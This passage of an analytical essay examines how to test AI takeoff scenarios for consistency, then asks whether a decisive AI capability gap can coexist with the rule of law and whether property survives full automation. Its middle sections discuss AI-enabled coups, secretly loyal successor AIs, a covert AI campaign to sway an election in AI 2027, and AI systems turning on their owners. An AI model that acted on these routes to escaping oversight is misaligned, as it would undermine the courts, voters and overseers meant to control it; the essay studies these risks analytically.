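A defender of the method can also reply that anyone who writes a takeoff story has to guess, and that a matrix at least shows readers where the guesses are. But writing a guess down doesn't make it more accurate, and a number can make it look like a measurement. The reply is strongest when the analyst also tests how much each guess matters. In the catch-up matrix, law-following AI could push towards binding law by any positive amount without changing the verdicts, so the exact figure doesn't matter. In the runaway matrix, the verdict changes when the figure crosses 3. If the experts can't say which side of 3 it lies on, the analyst should enter a range and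 report that the matrix doesn't settle whether law can bind the leader.

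## Checking the order of events

Pairwise checks and CIB test whether a set of states fits together at one moment. Even when the matrix leaves no question open, they don't test how the world reached those states or how long it can stay in them. This limit matters little for a scenario about a stable future, but most of a takeoff scenario happens between stable states.

In a path check, the checker goes through the events in order and asks at each step whether the next event could happen, given what has already happened. The checker also asks whether everything that is supposed to last, such as a treaty or a court order, still has what it depends on.

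### Unstable combinations can exist for a while

Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, describe inconsistent combinations as situations prone to change. They think these deserve study because the world is always changing and may have no final state. An inconsistent combination can exist for a while, just as an insolvent company can trade for months before it closes.

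In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people keep their property until the plague of mid-2030, although by the end of 2028 this is the part of the scenario least consistent with the rest. Property rights could plausibly last eighteen months after the law stops working, for example because the AIs benefit from people's cooperation while the robot factories are being built. If property rights lasted fifty years, the author would need another reason, because the factories would have been finished long before.

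### Stable combinations can be out of reach

A combination can also pass the CIB test even if no other combination leads to it. Schweizer and colleagues give an example with three factors (population, income and education), each of which can be low, medium or high. They started from each of the 27 combinations and traced where succession, the step-by-step repair of inconsistent factors, ended. When all inconsistent factors change at once, 15 combinations end at low population, high income and high education. The combination of high population, low income and low education is reached only from itself. Yet it supports itself almost as strongly as the first, since the impact scores of its three states add up to 33, compared with 34.

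When the factors change one at a time, fastest first, six combinations end there instead of one. Whether a state can be reached also depends on the starting point. Some countries are in this poverty trap today because they started there, so they didn't need a route into it.

The takeoff matrix has the same feature. Suppose takeoff begins with a narrow gap, binding law, confined defences and honoured property. Only the defences are inconsistent, so succession changes them to widespread and stops at "narrow, binds, widespread, honoured". The opposite combination, "decisive, nominal, confined, ignored", is just as stable, but succession never reaches it from this start. The gap stays narrow because its two states tie at 0, and succession leaves a tied factor unchanged.

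Schweizer and colleagues point out that succession makes sense only for factors that can change back, such as growth, which can rise and fall. A technology can't go from invented to not invented. Takeoff scenarios include many such one-way events, such as publishing a model that anyone can then copy, and a checker has to mark these by hand.

### A matrix for each period

Analysts can bring time into CIB by using several matrices. Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, in *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures*, proposed a version called dynamic CIB because energy scenarios often extend past trends in a straight line. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, describes how it works. Analysts solve a matrix for the first period and check whether any factor has crossed a threshold. If one has, they build a new matrix for the next period,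 and the results form a tree of possible paths. The work is slow because analysts have to solve the earlier matrices before they know which later ones the experts will need.

Zhao instead has the experts fill in a separate matrix for each period at the outset, using the same factors and states throughout. For each period, the analyst finds the consistent combinations and picks the one with the greatest weight, which is the number of starting combinations that lead to it by succession. These picks, in order, form the path. Separate matrices could suit takeoff scenarios, because a stolen model may close a gap in its first year but barely narrow it in its third.

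The weights don't support Zhao's claim that the chain can depict the most probable path, because they count every starting combination equally, whereas the world starts from just one. The procedure also doesn't test whether one period's pick can turn into the next period's. Zhao admits that if a matrix treats good and bad states symmetrically, the chain can put an extremely good period next to an extremely bad one.

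The four-factor takeoff matrix is symmetrical in this way. If its factors change one at a time in the order gap, defences, law, property, eight of the 16 possible combinations end at each of the two consistent ones. In a chain built from this matrix, everyone could lose their property in one period and regain it in the next with no event in between. Zhao suggests giving better states extra weight in studies of development, or letting experts vote, but neither method tests the transition. It is safer to start each period from the combination that ended the last one, as Ross and Ross did in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*.

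### Temporary shocks

A brief shock can let a path reach a stable combination that it could not reach otherwise. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) adds shocks to CIB paths and measures how far each path strays from consistency. The main measure, the disequilibrium burden, is the sum of a path's inconsistency scores over all periods.

In the takeoff example, suppose a breakthrough briefly pushes the gap one point towards "decisive" before the defences can spread. The gap changes fastest, followed by defences, law and property.

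| Step | Gap | Law | Defences | Property | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | narrow | binds | confined | honoured | 4 |
| Breakthrough | decisive | binds | confined | honoured | 6 |
| Law gives way | decisive | nominal | confined | honoured | 6 |
| Property follows | decisive | nominal | confined | ignored | 0 |

The burden is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, compared with 4 on the undisturbed route. The push can end right after the breakthrough without changing the outcome, because the gap's two states then tie again and the gap stays decisive while the law gives way. If the same one-point push arrives after the defences have spread, it has no effect, because the gap scores 2 for "narrow" and −2 for "decisive". The same shock therefore leads to opposite endings depending on when it arrives, and checking the two endings can't reveal this.

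The burden depends on how the analyst divides time. If each step in the table lasted two periods instead of one, the total would double even though the story had not changed.

Ross's own illustration has a similar weakness. It reuses the matrix for Germany's energy transition and makes the random disturbances to it 4.5 times as strong in 2030. Over 500 runs, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent combination, and the average burden was 16.5. But Ross allowed at most seven single-factor changes per period. Without that cap, most periods would have ended at the same combination, one in line with net-zero emissions. The 43% is partly a result of the cap, so it doesn't estimate how unsettled Germany will be. The runs also start with every factor in its middle state rather than its actual state in Germany.

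In another set of runs, Ross treated the matrix as uncertain and redrew its scores in every period, with a spread six times as wide in 2050 as in 2025. High emissions were the final outcome in 14 of these 500 runs (2.8%) and in almost none of the runs outside this set. A planner who used only the central matrix could have missed that outcome. Ross cautions that 2.8% is a share of simulations, not a tested probability, and that dynamic CIB carries expert judgement forward in time and is not a validated model of how a real system adjusts.

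### Rules that must hold throughout

Both of these approaches move from one combination to the next without describing the events in between. *Polyscene* (October 2026) works with events instead. The user describes a starting situation and the events that could occur, including what each event requires and changes. A program then searches for sequences of events that obey a set of rules, up to a maximum length.

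A simplified model of the 1973 oil crisis shows why the rules have to cover whole sequences. The model has five possible events: war breaks out, an oil importer resupplies its ally, a cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importer's economy grows. In the sequence "war, resupply, embargo, split", each event is possible when it occurs, because the cartel is united when it imposes the embargo and just before it splits. After the split, though, a divided cartel is still enforcing an embargo, which the modellers regard as a contradiction.

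A requirement attached to an event can't catch this in general, because the program tests it only at the moment of that event. The modellers could let the cartel split only when there is no embargo, but they would have to repeat this for every other event that might divide it. A standing rule covers all of them at once:

always: if an embargo is in force, the cartel is united

Because none of the five events lifts an embargo, the rule also means that the cartel in this model can never split once an embargo begins. It would be more realistic to let a split end the embargo. Anyone who writes a standing rule has to decide whether an event that would break it can't occur or instead ends the older state.

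The same kinds of rule work for takeoff.

| Kind of rule | Example from *Polyscene* | Takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before an event | a country must mass forces before it strikes, unless the two are already at war | engineers must design a chip before anyone trains AI on it |
| Needed while a state lasts | an embargo needs a united cartel | a court order needs someone who can enforce it |
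| Limit on reversal | a country can't undo its last move towards another until the other has acted | nobody can recall a model that anyone could download |
| Motive | an action must serve the actor's goals, answer another's action or prepare the way for one that does | a government must have a reason to start a secret AI project |
| Consequence | a war must lead someone to respond | the theft of a model must affect what someone does next |

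The last two kinds of rule concern plausibility or good storytelling, not consistency. In the oil model, the sequence "war, split, growth" fails only because nobody responds to the war, but a war could leave an importer's behaviour unchanged. A checker looking for contradictions should keep these rules separate. Motive rules are also hard to apply to an AI whose goals are unknown. If the oil model had left out the cartel's wish for an embargo, the program would have rejected the embargo as unmotivated.

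The software's standing rules can only forbid pairs of states, although the mathematics behind it allows any formula. The earlier computing budget example would therefore need an extra factor here too.

### Five events from January 2021

*Polyscene* tested the program on conflicts among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The starting position came from news data and other records available by 1 January 2021, when none of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. Each sequence could contain at most five events, drawn from 65 types ranging from public statements to attacks.

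The program found eight possible outcomes, each a different set of wars. Five pairs of countries fought in at least one outcome. By 1 January 2026, three of the five had actually fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, nor had Russia and the United States. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

The starting data already marked seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile, including all three pairs that fought real wars. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three wars 29% of the time, compared with only about 2% when picking five from all 15, so random picking from the full set is a weak baseline. The team also published its model after the wars had happened, and it calls the comparison an illustration rather than a standalone test.

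Some sequences reached the right outcome through the wrong events, so a correct outcome is weak evidence for the steps that led to it. In the sequence that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia and then threatens Russia, which masses forces and attacks. Russia did mass forces in 2021, but an appeal to Iran is an odd way to reach the invasion.

With a limit of five events, the program missed some outcomes. In June 2025, Russia was at war with Ukraine while Iran was at war with the United States, but the program found this combination only when it could use seven events. The limit also doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time, because a two-day exchange of strikes and a year of mobilisation would each count as one event.

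In a second test, the program checked whether a European manufacturer supplied through the Suez Canal would face a canal closure, diverted ships or a stopped production line. It found the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but with a blocked canal as the cause instead of attacks on ships. It missed the stops in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a stop requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is already six events. Raising the limit to seven still did not produce a stop or any other new outcome.

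The Panama Canal model had no event for moving cargo by rail, and no limit could fix that gap. During the drought that began in 2023, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, but in the model, the ships went round South America instead. Takeoff models are likely to have more such gaps, because nobody has a record of past takeoffs to draw the events from.

### A court order in month nine

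The rules need dates as well as a count of events, because a few months can decide the outcome of a takeoff. Suppose a developer in a scenario gains a decisive gap over its rivals in month 6, and a court orders it to stop its most advanced work in month 9. The developer obeys because it has to. After four months without that work, its rivals have caught up, and the gap is narrow again from month 13.

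Under the standing rule, the order binds in a given month only if someone outside the developer can enforce it that month. Institutions can enforce orders for a while after the gap becomes decisive, because the developer may still need outside electricity, banks or staff. Let *d* be the number of months between the gap becoming decisive and institutions losing this power. They lose it at the start of month 6 + *d*, unless the gap has closed by then.

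| Delay *d* | Institutions lose their grip | Months in which the order binds | Can the order close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 months | month 6 to 9 | none | no |
| 4 months | month 10 | 9 | no, it lapses after one month |
| 5 months | month 11 | 9 and 10 | no, it lapses after two |
| 6 months | month 12 | 9 to 11 | no, it lapses after three |
| 7 months or more | never, since the gap closes first | 9 to 12 | yes |

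If the gap appears in month *g*, the order comes in month *c* and the stop has to last *s* months, the story passes when

*d* ≥ *c* − *g* + *s*

Here that is 9 − 6 + 4 = 7. A checker who tested the court order only on its issue date would accept a four-month delay, making the same mistake as in the embargo example.

CIB and the path check give different results for this scenario in both month 9 and month 13. In month 9 the scenario combines a decisive gap with binding law. The four-factor matrix rejects that combination whatever the delay, but the path check allows it if *d* is at least 4, because the combination only has to last for a while. By month 13, the end of the scenario, there is a narrow gap and binding law. CIB accepts this ending if defences have spread and property is safe, but the path check rejects it when *d* is below 7, because the scenario's order of events can't have led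 to it.

If a scenario fails the check, the court could still issue the order and the developer could still stop, but it would be stopping voluntarily, and the author would have to explain why. A single cut-off month is also a simplification, since institutions may weaken gradually and the developer may try to speed this up.

If experts put the delay at five to nine months, the check doesn't settle whether the story works, because the story needs a delay of at least seven. The author can defend a delay that long or change the dates. Each month earlier that the court acts shortens the required delay by a month. With an order in month 7, the story would need a delay of only five months and would pass the check for any delay in the experts' range.

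## Can a decisive capability gap coexist with the rule of law?

The four-factor takeoff matrix excluded the combination of a decisive capability gap and binding law. Adding law-following AI made the combination permissible again, and the path check allowed it for a few months. All three results reflect a doubt that anyone strong enough to overpower the state would obey a court. Whether that doubt is justified depends partly on evidence, but first on what an author means by "decisive gap" and "binding law".

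### What it means for law to bind

A capability gap is decisive if the leader could overpower its own government, and law is binding if it can in fact constrain the leader. If "constrain" means that the state would win even if the leader resisted with everything it had, then combining the two is a logical contradiction, because the leader and the state can't both win an all-out fight. The pair therefore gets an X in a pairwise check, which eliminates 8 of the 32 combinations.

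If the author means only that the leader does comply with the law, that is consistent with "could overpower". The army of an established democracy could usually overpower the supreme court, and most such armies never try. The two assumptions then leave open why the leader obeys and how long those reasons will last. But this meaning is very loose, since a tyrant who has happened to agree with every ruling so far would count as bound by law.

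A stricter meaning is that the leader would comply even if it didn't want to, because its staff or its AI would refuse to help it break the law. This is closest to the matrix's sense of "binds", but it makes "decisive" ambiguous. If the strongest AI refuses illegal orders, its owner can't use it against the government, so in one sense the owner couldn't overpower anyone and the gap isn't decisive. The two assumptions are consistent only if the gap is defined by what the AI systems are strong enough to do, regardless of whom they obey.

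| "The law binds the leader" | "The gap is decisive" | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| The state would win an all-out fight | The leader would win it | No, by definition |
| The leader obeys, for whatever reason | The leader would win a fight | Yes, while the reason lasts |
| Staff or AI would refuse to help the leader break the law | The leader could get its AI to win a fight with the state | No, by definition |
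| Staff or AI would refuse to help the leader break the law | The AI is strong enough to win, whoever it obeys | Yes, if the refusal is dependable |

### Why power might escape the law

Courts need people to carry out their orders, such as police officers, bank staff who freeze accounts, and engineers who switch off machines. These people can enforce an order only if they have superior force or if whoever defies it can't manage without them. A decisive capability gap removes their superior force, so enforcement then depends on whether they are still needed.

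*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could mean leaders no longer need other people's cooperation. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI surpassed the best human experts, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to the leader alone. Strikes and civil disobedience could then become ineffective, and the leader could eventually replace even loyal supporters.

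Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes the AI needs no more computing power than a human brain, which may be far too optimistic. But even a thousandth of that workforce would be at least 5 million workers, more than the civilian workforce of the US federal government.

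The argument holds only if the gap is decisive and people are replaceable. A developer might have AI that could win a short conflict but still depend on power-station crews and chip factories a month later. None of the five factors covers whether the leader still needs people. Even with a sixth factor for this, a pairwise grid would miss the inconsistency, because it arises only when a decisive gap, replaceable people and binding law are combined. For example, if people are replaceable but the gap is narrow, the state can still uphold the law by force.

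But full automation may not be necessary. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a small part of the armed forces when the rest stayed out, so a leader might need to replace far fewer people than a modern state employs.

The argument also depends on the AI being loyal to the leader, which Forethought doesn't think would happen by default. It expects pressure on developers to make AI follow the law, especially AI used by armies and governments. But it worries that AI could become loyal to a leader before anyone plans a coup. In one of its hypothetical examples, a government rushes to buy military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. Such examples show how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

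Coexistence can end because the leader escapes the law, but it can also end because lawmakers close the gap. A legislature that can still restrain a company with a decisive lead has a strong reason to end that lead while it can, by breaking up the company or making it share its technology. That reason is weaker if the state wants the company to keep its lead, for instance to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

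All this counts strongly against the pair but doesn't rule it out, so the pair should get a K in a pairwise grid, not an X. Forethought itself believes countermeasures could make the risk of an AI-enabled coup very low.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode.

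This is good evidence that a government can restrain a leading AI developer. But Anthropic had only a narrow lead over its competitors, and it relied on staff, customers and hardware within reach of American law. People who think a decisive gap would destroy the rule of law would expect such a company to obey, and so would people who disagree. If both groups give obedience a 95% chance, observing it doesn't change the odds between their theories, because the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1.

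The episode also shows an executive department constraining a company, but the rule of law requires that courts and legislatures can constrain the executive too. Whether Anthropic obeyed the officials does not settle whether anyone could have stopped them. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet the Lawfare analysis calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

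A better test would be a case where a developer far ahead of everyone else obeys an order it has the means and motive to defy, but no such case exists yet.

### Lawful ways to hold a decisive lead

The leader might be a constitutional state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, partly because AI could help a state repress its citizens on an unprecedented scale. That is a reason to prefer an American lead only if the rule of law survives in the United States while it leads.

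But somebody inside the state has to give the AI its orders. If that person is the president, the checker has to ask whether Congress and the courts could restrain the president, which is the original problem with a different leader. Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

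Dividing control makes the idea of a lawful state more convincing. Suppose an AI acts only on orders that six of ten committee members approve, and each member independently has a 20% chance of being willing to back a power grab. The chance of finding six willing members is

P(at least 6 of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 10 ≈ 0.637%

With one person in charge, the chance would be 20%. The committee's advantage over one person depends heavily on its members' independence. If one patron appoints all ten and they always agree, the chance is 20% again. Even with independent members, if the committee faced a new, independent temptation every year, the chance of at least one willing majority over 30 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.00637)³⁰, or about 17%.

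Forethought recommends dividing control over AI systems too. Militaries would buy AI from several suppliers, several independent groups would have access to the strongest systems, and no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Developers could also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. *AI 2027* argues that if developers can make AI loyal to particular people, they can very likely make it loyal to the law. In a constitutional crisis where it isn't clear who is right, military AI could leave the matter to human soldiers.

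A harder problem is that some dangerous orders may be legal. Kokotajlo's team and Forethought both warn that an executive might break no law by ordering an AI to make its successor secretly loyal to that executive. The first AI would then have followed the law while creating a successor that was free to help overthrow it. A scenario that relies on law-following AI therefore needs a rule about successors, and someone outside the project who can check that developers follow it. Even then, a leader could use superhuman campaign advice to win elections and then change the law legally.

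Leaders may also obey the law out of habit, or because they think they should. Coups are rare in stable democracies, but every army so far has been able to refuse orders, so the record doesn't show how much of this comes from leaders' scruples and how much from their expectation that soldiers would refuse. Forethought suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that remove easy opportunities could help preserve the habit of obeying the law. Leaders who don't yet know who will control the strongest AI also have a selfish reason to support such safeguards now.

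### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a contributor to that scenario, compares superintelligence to this monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb, but the United States did not attack. Constitutional government continued at home. President Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in 1946, and he had to win the 1948 election to stay in office.

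The essay overstates its case when it treats the nuclear monopoly as a guarantee of victory. The American arsenal was small in those years, and the Soviet army was large. The monopoly also differed from a decisive lead in AI in several other ways.

| | Nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Decisive lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use against domestic opponents | almost none | potentially very great |
| People needed to use it | crews, commanders and weapons workers | perhaps very few |
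| Effect on the next generation of the technology | bombs didn't design better bombs | AI can speed up AI research |
| Danger to its owner | accidents | accidents, and AI that pursues its own goals |

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that a president could hardly become dictator by threatening to bomb American cities, whereas superintelligence would be effective at everything, "including internal political struggles". He also thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their owners.

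The American nuclear monopoly is therefore not an example of a decisive capability gap coexisting with the rule of law. Truman could not have used the bombs to overpower Congress, so at most the gap was decisive abroad and narrow at home. The monopoly is still evidence against the assumption that whoever has an overwhelming advantage will use it. But the essay attributes the restraint to Americans not being "psychos", and the next holder of such an advantage may have a different character.

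A decisive capability gap between states may also never open. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. This would protect states from one another, but not necessarily citizens from their own rulers. A president whom China could still resist might be able to ignore every American court, so a scenario could combine a narrow gap between states with law that exists only in name.

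### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* puts the strongest AI under a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The White House first creates this committee by expanding a contract with OpenBrain. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force rivals to sell their computing hardware to OpenBrain, so in this case the law widens the capability gap.

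A footnote explains that no court intervenes because the rivals' leaders, in return for joining the merged project, accept token payments and don't sue. That is plausible, but it means no court rules on the most important transfer of power in the story, so the reader can't tell whether a court could have stopped it.

The committee adopts several safeguards. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and the AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change its successors' goals. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to plot in secret. These rules mainly protect members from each other, and an open majority could still approve whatever it liked. Kokotajlo's team accepts this, saying that Congress could do little if all the AI systems opposed it but could have real influence if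 the committee were split.

The November 2028 election is the best evidence in the story that the law still works. The committee gives both main parties the same access to superhuman campaign advice. But in May, OpenBrain releases a superhuman model to the public with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI, which, according to a footnote, the public doesn't know about. The vice president, whose administration pushed AI forward, trails badly in March but is five points ahead by September.

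Kokotajlo's team credits the recovery to greater openness, a slower arms build-up and a treaty with China. But if AI was the administration's main liability, a hidden campaign to make voters like AI would probably help its candidate, even if both sides got equal help with their speeches. An election is a weak constraint on a leader who can secretly tilt it. A reader could easily miss this because the instructions and the vote are six months apart.

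Another distant pair is more consistent. Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain in February 2027, yet the committee fears their reaction in 2028. The leaked memo alerts Congress between those dates, and frightening individual committee members with exposure takes less power than halting a company. A checker could mark this pair K.

Kokotajlo's team writes that the committee can't hold the real power indefinitely while leaving democracy mostly alone, and that the decisive struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, out of public view. If members then gave control to Congress, Congress would become the leader, and the rule of law would depend on whether courts and voters could constrain it. If members kept control, the law would exist in name only. The team gives reasons for both outcomes. Some members might expose a plot on principle, while others might fear that superintelligent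 investigators would uncover their past crimes if they gave up power.

In the slowdown ending, a decisive capability gap therefore coexists with the rule of law for a limited time, which could end in either of two ways. This isn't a contradiction, but the scenario leaves out which of the two the committee chose and why.

### A plan to postpone the problem until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reported that the scenario calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

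For most of the 2030s, the plan avoids the disputed combination of a decisive capability gap and the rule of law by keeping the gap narrow. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to both scenarios, explains that the two countries set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, while inspectors from each side monitor the other's data centres. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that developers would publish their training logs, so other companies could catch up and outsiders could see what goals a developer was giving its AI.

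The team estimates that inspections by the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A more serious objection concerns the hardware that everyone knows about. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If the burst would have taken a year in 2030, then after *x* tenfold increases it takes

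365 / 5ˣ days

The burst would take about two weeks in 2033 (*x* = 2) and 14 hours in 2040 (*x* = 4). It would take three days at the start of 2035, when *x* would be about 3 according to Forethought's figures for the growth of computing power. An international response that needs three days to detect and stop a cheat would therefore be fast enough in 2033 but too slow after about 2035. The capability gap is narrow throughout, but it could become decisive within a week.

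The plan would enforce the agreement by letting each side destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such a strike. If the United States cheated and China struck, both countries would lose their data centres and much of their industry, and the United States might already have copied its new AI elsewhere. The agreement binds its members only while they are able and willing to punish each other.

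After 2040, the plan in *Introducing Plan A* combines a decisive capability gap with the rule of law, which it avoids doing before then. Governments would hand AI systems the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons, while people would continue to decide policy. If someone attempted a coup, the AI would refuse to take part. These systems, and the superintelligence they go on to build, could presumably overpower any court, so the rule of law would depend on their continuing to uphold it.

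The order of events is still better in this plan than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In the plan, researchers must first establish that the AI is trustworthy, and Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can continue indefinitely if the researchers can't do so. In the slowdown ending, China is close behind, so OpenBrain builds a superintelligence while its experts still disagree about whether it is safe.

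### Repairing the scenario

Suppose a draft scenario contains the sentence "In 2031 the company has a decisive lead, and the courts still restrain it." The writer can address the possible conflict by weakening either the lead or the courts' restraint, adding a condition, or limiting the period in which both hold.

| Repair | Revised version | What the author must now explain |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the gap | The company is far ahead of every foreign rival but couldn't overpower its own government | how the government stays strong enough |
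| Weaken the law | The company obeys the courts because its directors choose to | what might change the directors' minds |
| Add a condition | The company's AI refuses illegal orders, and outside inspectors test every new version | how the inspectors got access in time |
| Limit the period | The courts restrain the company for eight months, while it still needs outside staff | what happens in the ninth month |

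Weakening the assumption of a decisive gap often changes the story least, because many plots need only a lead over foreign rivals. The checker can then split the capability factor into two questions, one about rivals abroad and one about the government at home. Weakening the assumption that the rule of law holds is honest but reassures the reader less, because the outcome then depends on the directors' continued goodwill.

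Stating a condition that a scenario already depends on doesn't make the scenario less likely. It only shows the reader why the probability was already low. The scenario also needs to specify when the condition is met. Forethought stresses that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, so it would be too late to bring in inspectors after the lead becomes decisive.

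A time limit works better in the middle of a scenario than at its end. If the scenario ends with a decisive leader still bound by law, the author also needs one of the other repairs.

After any repair, the checker has to test all the assumptions together again, because the new one may affect other factors. For example, an author might give Congress and the courts their own copies of the strongest AI so that they can restrain the company. But Congress and the courts might then be able to resist the company by force, in which case its lead would no longer be decisive.

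## Can private property survive full automation?

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* assumes that people's property claims survive takeoff. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel base their forecast on the same assumption. They expect that after full automation, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when it happened, or to their heirs. Several critics replied that today's owners would not keep their property if AI could do all the work.

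Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that these machines are plentiful. People might still work, and wages could even be high, but production would no longer depend on human labour.

### From complements to substitutes

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as tools, machines and buildings. At present, production requires both capital and labour. A third hammer adds little to what a worker with two hands can do, so as capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less than the one before and workers become more valuable.

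Suppose 100 machines each earn their owners $10 a year, or $1,000 in total. The owners build another 100, but there are too few workers to run them all, so earnings fall to $4 per machine and $800 in total. The investment has reduced the owners' combined income. If robots could run the new machines, earnings might fall only to $9 per machine, and the total would rise to $1,800. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in the first case and gross substitutes in the second.

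In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. His argument requires capital to be a good substitute for labour, and Trammell and Patel think it was a poor one in the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although the amount of capital has grown enormously. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

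Full automation would remove this brake on inequality. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which labour's share of income falls towards zero and wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a 2026 paper, concludes from this that in the long run only the distribution of capital will determine how income is distributed.

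Trammell has since described the result as less certain. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that capital's share could rise or fall, because people might have all the machine-made goods they want and spend the rest of their money on human performers and carers. He still expects it to rise, because machines keep producing new things that people want. A medieval Mongolian who foresaw automation might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers, without anticipating the new goods they would want.

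### A small advantage over a hundred years

The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-owned public stock, and the poorest half own 1%. If every fortune grew at the same rate after full automation, these percentages would never change. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discussed such a forecast in early 2025, based on the idea that everyone would have equally good AI investment advice.

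Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen instead, because the rich save more of their income and can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors can't. Suppose the richest 1% earn 12.5% a year and reinvest 80% of it, so their wealth grows by 10%. Everyone else earns 10% and reinvests 70%, so their wealth grows by 7%. After *t* years, the share that belongs to the original 1% and their heirs is

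54 × 1.10ᵗ / (54 × 1.10ᵗ + 46 × 1.07ᵗ)

| Years | Share of the richest 1% | Share of the poorest half | Wealth of the poorest half, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 1% | 1 × |
| 25 | 70% | 0.65% | 5 × |
| 50 | 82% | 0.38% | 29 × |
| 100 | 95% | 0.11% | 868 × |

The poorest half become 868 times richer, even though their share of total wealth falls by almost nine-tenths. But growth helps only people who start with some wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or owe more than they own, and if their wages disappeared, they would depend on gifts or government payments.

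### Which assumptions the critics reject

In his Stratechery newsletter article *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson finds it odd to assume that AI could do everything and humans could still control it. He thinks a future in which humans lose control is more realistic. He finds it equally odd to assume that AI could do everything and the property law of 2025 would still apply, because he expects abundance to change what people understand by property. Both objections concern plausibility, so in a pairwise grid they would justify a K (only just possible) but not an X (impossible).

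Thompson also thinks the essay's view of human nature is one-sided, because it assumes that people will still envy those who have more, but not that they will still want things made or done by other people, which would keep some humans in work. The two assumptions are consistent, since someone can envy a neighbour's galaxy and still buy machine-made furniture. If the preference for human work were strong enough to keep labour scarce, full automation in the essay's sense wouldn't have happened.

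In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists eight premises behind the essay's conclusion, four of them unstated. He agrees that the conclusion follows from them but rejects the premises as a set. Mainly, he thinks people can't keep owning most of the capital if AI outperforms them at everything. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it. If they aren't allowed to, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system will stop working.

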